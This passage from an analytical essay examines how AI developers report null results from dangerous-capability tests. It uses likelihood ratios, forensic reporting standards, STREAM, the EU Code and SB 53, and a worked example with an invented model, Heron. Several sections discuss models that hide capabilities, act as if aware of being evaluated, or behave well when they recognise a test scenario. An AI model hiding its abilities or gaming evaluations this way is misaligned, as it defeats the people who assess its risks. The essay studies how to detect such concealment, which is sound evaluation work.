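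Other critics make the opposite complaint, that companies release their models whatever the test results. Their best example is Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wanted to rule out that the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, but the model roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the cutoff for ruling this out. Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. Some respondents thought that it could with sufficiently powerful tools, and an experimental set-up had more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, commented that Anthropic "went forward anyway based on a survey", though he agreed that the model could be released under the existing protections.

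Anthropic can reasonably argue that a mistake about the threshold would have changed little in practice. Its policy required two safeguards above that threshold: a certain level of security and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. The model already had the security, and Anthropic prepared a report on sabotage risk to serve as the written case. Even so, when the automated tests no longer supported its conclusion, Anthropic kept the conclusion and relied on other evidence.

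The complaint is too sweeping as a description of the industry, because test results have changed which safeguards a model gets. For instance, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together but applied stricter protections only to Opus, having found that Sonnet's capabilities did not approach the relevant threshold. But test results have rarely changed whether a model is released. The quality of the safeguards therefore matters more than the test, and outsiders can seldom check it. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's system card, argues that outsiders would find it practically impossible to disprove a claim that the promised security controls were in place.

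Bova and colleagues warn that competition can prevent developers from acting even on good estimates of danger. The temptation to rely on a null result probably grows at higher thresholds, where safeguards cost more and a null result saves the developer more money. With Opus 4, Anthropic adopted one level of safeguards as a precaution and ruled out the need for the stricter next level. Companies have shown that they will adopt moderately expensive safeguards without proof of danger, but not yet that they would delay a profitable model for months because a test was not sensitive enough.

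## What a report of a null result should disclose

A report that says only "no dangerous capability was found" doesn't give readers enough information to calculate a likelihood ratio. *Sensitivity disclosure* means reporting, along with a null result, how likely the test was to find the capability or behaviour if it was there. Many studies of firearm examiners lack the equivalent figure.

### What the reader has to know

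The ratio compares a dangerous model with a harmless one, so readers need the developer's definition of "dangerous". A usable definition specifies the capability, the people who might misuse it, their resources, and the success rate that would cause concern. The developer should also state when it settled on the definition.

Readers need the number of separate tasks as well as the number of runs to calculate an upper bound on the model's success rate. The developer should describe the elicitation, including the prompts, tools, token budget and staff time. It should also report whether the testers removed refusals and whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

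Readers also need to know how many planted cases the test found and how many clean models it flagged. If the model showed signs of evaluation awareness, the developer should report them and explain how it measured them.

A failed run is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if that lack caused the failure, and the cause is hard to document. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the same difficulty in certifying the security of computer products. If an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the device closed the connection but not why. An AI model's run may likewise fail because the model refused, time ran out or a tool broke. The developer should report how many runs ended in each way and whether anyone read the transcripts.

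Readers also need a list of tests that the developer planned but did not run or finish. Without one, they cannot tell whether a test found nothing or was never completed. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of AI evaluation results, treats every blank field as "a claim not made".

The developer should identify the version it tested. Patel points out that a security certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration. AI testers often receive an early version of a model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Claude Opus 4.6, so the developer should explain how the tested version differs from the released one.

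### One sentence rewritten

Suppose a developer has tested whether an invented model, Heron, can break into company networks, and plans to write "No dangerous capability was found." A full disclosure might read:

> We tested whether Heron could break into a small company's network for a criminal group with $50,000 to spend on computing. Before testing, we decided that a success rate of 5 percent or more would be dangerous, and that a single success would count as finding the capability. We started 320 runs, eight on each of 40 simulated networks. Twenty ended when a server crashed. We read all 20 transcripts, and each crash came before Heron had contacted the server. Heron failed in the other 300 runs. Allowing for similar results on the same network, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate in this set-up is 2.3 percent. Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and tools.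 We used a version trained not to refuse, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The number of steps Heron completed was still rising at that limit. In 36 of the 300 runs, Heron wrote that it might be in a test. We did not look for signs that it suspected this without writing it. We ran the same test on 20 older models that we knew had the capability. The test detected it in all ten that used it openly and in six of the ten that we had trained to hide it. It flagged none of ten models without the capability. We did not test several copies of Heron working together. We tested the version of 3 March, and the released version has had two more weeks of training.

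A reader can now estimate the ratio. If half of dangerous models would hide the capability, the test misses about 20 percent of dangerous models, the ratio is 0.20, and a 20 percent prior falls to 4.8 percent. If all of them would hide it, the ratio is 0.40 and the same prior falls to 9.1 percent.

The disclosed upper bound of 2.3 percent hardly affects this estimate. The 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 130 independent ones, and a model that did not hide its ability and succeeded 5 percent of the time would fail 130 independent runs in a row only about once in 800 tests, so most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that Heron hid what it could do.

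If Heron had succeeded in all 20 crashed runs, its success rate would have been 6 percent, above the threshold. A successful attack can also crash a server, so the developer had to check that Heron had not caused the crashes.

### The forensic guideline

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) approved version 3.0 of its guideline on evaluative reporting in 2015. The glossary includes the sentence "No result is also a finding." Under the guideline, the examiner lists the possible findings before an examination and assigns each a probability under each side's account, "at least within an order of magnitude". If the list includes finding nothing, the examiner can calculate the likelihood ratio for a failed search before starting the search.

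A forensic examiner should not normally change the question after seeing the results. ENFSI gives the example of a suspect who allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window whose two sheets of glass can be told apart. The examiner expects to find many fragments from both sheets on the suspect's clothes but finds only two, which match one sheet. Reporting only on whether those two fragments came from that sheet would be misleading, because the missing glass counts against the allegation. A developer would make a similar switch if it set out to test whether a model helps novices, saw worrying scores, and then reported only that the model did not help experts.

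The examiner's report must indicate the size of the likelihood ratio and may also express it in words. On ENFSI's illustrative scale, findings that are 2 to 10 times as probable under one account as under the other give it "weak support", findings that are 10 to 100 times as probable give it "moderate support", and strong support starts at 1,000. Heron's ratio of 0.20 means that the null result is five times as probable if the model is harmless, which is weak support for harmlessness.

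If a test never raises false alarms, its null results provide moderate support once its sensitivity reaches 90 percent and strong support once it reaches 99.9 percent. Moderate support can be enough for a decision. In the earlier example, a sensitivity of 96 percent would justify dropping a 10-unit safeguard, and that corresponds to a factor of about 25.

### The AI standard closest to it

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For full credit on one, a developer must state which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether it chose them before the test. Under another, the developer should state what evidence could have falsified its conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

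The table compares STREAM and the forensic guideline on each item that a reader needs.

| Item | ENFSI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis and threshold | Competing accounts, normally set before the examination | Scores that would rule the capability in or out, and when the developer set them |
| Trials and uncertainty | Advice to try different probabilities | Number of runs and a confidence interval |
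| Elicitation | Limits caused by an unsuitable examination strategy | Prompts, tools, sampling and computing limits |
| Detection rate | Probability of each possible finding under each account, kept in the case file | Not required |
| Evaluation awareness | Not applicable | Not required |
| Inconclusive and invalid runs | All results go into the evaluation | How far refusals affected the test |
| Tests not run | Limits caused by items the examiner could not get | Whether the developer tried other testing conditions |
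| Version tested | Items received and examined | Exact version, and whether it matches the released one |

A developer could therefore meet every STREAM criterion without telling readers how often its test misses a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM grades the reporting, so a report can comply even if its evaluations are highly flawed. A criterion on planted cases would help readers recognise such flaws.

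### Laws and official guidance

Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced methods. The clause gives no numerical threshold for "conclusively". Read strictly, it sets a standard that null results from weak tests would rarely meet, because those tests can miss a dangerous model.

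According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and to match the capabilities of the people who might misuse it. A signatory would therefore have to specify which potential misusers it was trying to match. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, a disclosure similar to the falsifying evidence requested under STREAM. But the AI Office protects confidential information, so outside readers may never see these details.

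In the United States, NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on voluntary draft guidance for automated benchmark tests, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI improves what people can do. That draft would be a good place to ask researchers to report a trial's statistical power, which readers needed to interpret Active Site's laboratory trial.

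The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, along with red teaming and tests of AI agents. An evaluator could follow it closely and still publish a null result without the information readers need to judge how much it should lower the estimated risk.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), signed into law on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. It does not prescribe how sensitive the tests must be. In *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

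SB 53 may still encourage fuller disclosure because, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, misleading statements can lead to civil liability. It is unclear whether a court would consider a truthful report of a null result misleading if the test had little chance of detecting anything. Publishing the test's detection rate would make a developer much less vulnerable to that claim.

### What companies have disclosed

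*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report contained an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions.

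The missing conditions matter most for a null result. If no score would have changed a developer's conclusion, the conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers can learn only from the scores. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies had not ignored the standard. The reports were also among the most detailed available, and some other companies published too little for Reed and colleagues to compare.

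Two of their examples show how an omission can make a model look less capable. In one, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of solving virology laboratory problems. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one answer. On a harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The apparent lack of progress may have arisen because the easier format could no longer distinguish the two models.

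Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test, but it makes the results look much less like a null result.

Elicitation details can change the result just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, whereas METR had earlier measured 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the difference, so readers could not tell how much of it was due to elicitation.

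Some null results have come with almost no detail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's statement that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" with Llama 3.1. The paper argues that companies should report tests both with and without safeguards. In its own tests, GPT-4o had some of the highest scores on chemistry questions and complied with half of the dangerous requests, a combination that neither result alone would have shown.

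Developers disclosed more in 2026. OpenAI's system cards for Astra and GPT-5.6 reported on refusals, unfinished tests and signs of evaluation awareness. These are all on the list above, but none is a detection rate.

### A missing answer counted as "no"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research in May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen no other evidence.

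Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative.

One missing answer can matter in a small survey. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model could not replace a researcher, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of all staff who think it could is 17 percent. If instead one of the 16 doesn't answer but would have said yes, the bound should be 26 percent.

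METR also questioned the hypothesis. Anthropic's argument concerned models that fully automate research, but METR pointed out that a model could add to the danger before then by substantially speeding up AI research. Even a perfect test for full automation could miss such a model.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes, so readers could see what the first version of the report had lacked.

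### Are the numbers too uncertain or too expensive?

The ratio of 0.20 is imprecise because it is based on only ten planted cases of each kind. The test of Heron might catch as few as 74 percent of open cases and 30 percent of hidden ones. If half of dangerous models hide the capability, the ratio would then be about 0.48, and the remaining risk would be 10.7 percent instead of 4.8 percent. Natural cases may also differ from planted ones, and confidence intervals don't account for that difference.

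This uncertainty is a reason to publish a range rather than leave readers to guess. ENFSI tells examiners to express their judgement as a number between 0 and 1, not with an undefined word such as "rare", and to disclose its basis. An examiner who knows too little to assign a ratio should not evaluate the strength of the findings. Apollo similarly declined to assess Opus 4.6. A developer that cannot assign a ratio can still publish its scores, but it should not cite them as a reason to do without safeguards.

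The amount of work required is a more serious objection. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to describe work that developers already do, and many of the answers take only a few sentences. Most of Heron's disclosure would take equally little work, but the planted cases would take much more. Running the full test on 30 extra models would take 9,600 runs, 30 times as many as the test of Heron itself. The developer could stop testing a model after its first success, but the 14 models in which the test found nothing would still need 4,480 runs in total.

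Developers can reduce this burden by measuring detection rates only for tests whose null results affect a decision. STREAM already calls for less information about evaluations that are not central to the safety assessment. The EU Code also ties the level of detail in reports to the size of the risk, and encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which could include planted models. To simplify the writing, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single standard for reports on internal use that would satisfy the EU Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

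### What to withhold, and who should see it

Some details are dangerous to publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that a full account of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would give the public a step-by-step guide. Test questions about weapons could also help an attacker directly.

Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the skill. This usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but in a deception evaluation it can make the model look safer than it is, because a model that has read the scenario may recognise it and behave well. The department wants evaluators to keep some test material private, and notes that leaks remain a substantial risk unless they withhold a large part of it. How much to withhold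 is unresolved.

Developers can publish their thresholds, run counts and detection rates while keeping the questions, attack methods and scenarios private. An attacker learns little from the fact that a test caught six of ten models trained to hide a capability, and a future model could not use that fact to recognise the test.

Someone outside the company should still check the private material. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in its report. Security certification already works this way. The laboratory sends its detailed technical report to the national scheme's reviewers, and the public sees a shorter one.

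In security certification, the vendor chooses and pays the testing laboratory, and researchers have found critical weaknesses in products certified at high levels. An attacker could use a paperclip to defeat one certified device for entering card PINs. An AI developer should therefore disclose who chose and paid the reviewer, and whether it could veto or edit the reviewer's statement.

The report should also describe what the developer removed. Under SB 53, developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers also need to know whether the missing material would raise or lower their estimate of the risk. In METR's October review of Anthropic, the withheld examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the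 public evidence did.

A trusted reviewer can publish a likelihood ratio without revealing the confidential evidence behind it. Suppose the public evidence about Heron suggests a ratio of 0.20, but the reviewer has read the private transcripts and thinks 0.50 is more realistic. Using the reviewer's ratio, a reader with a 20 percent prior would estimate the remaining risk at 11 percent instead of 4.8 percent.
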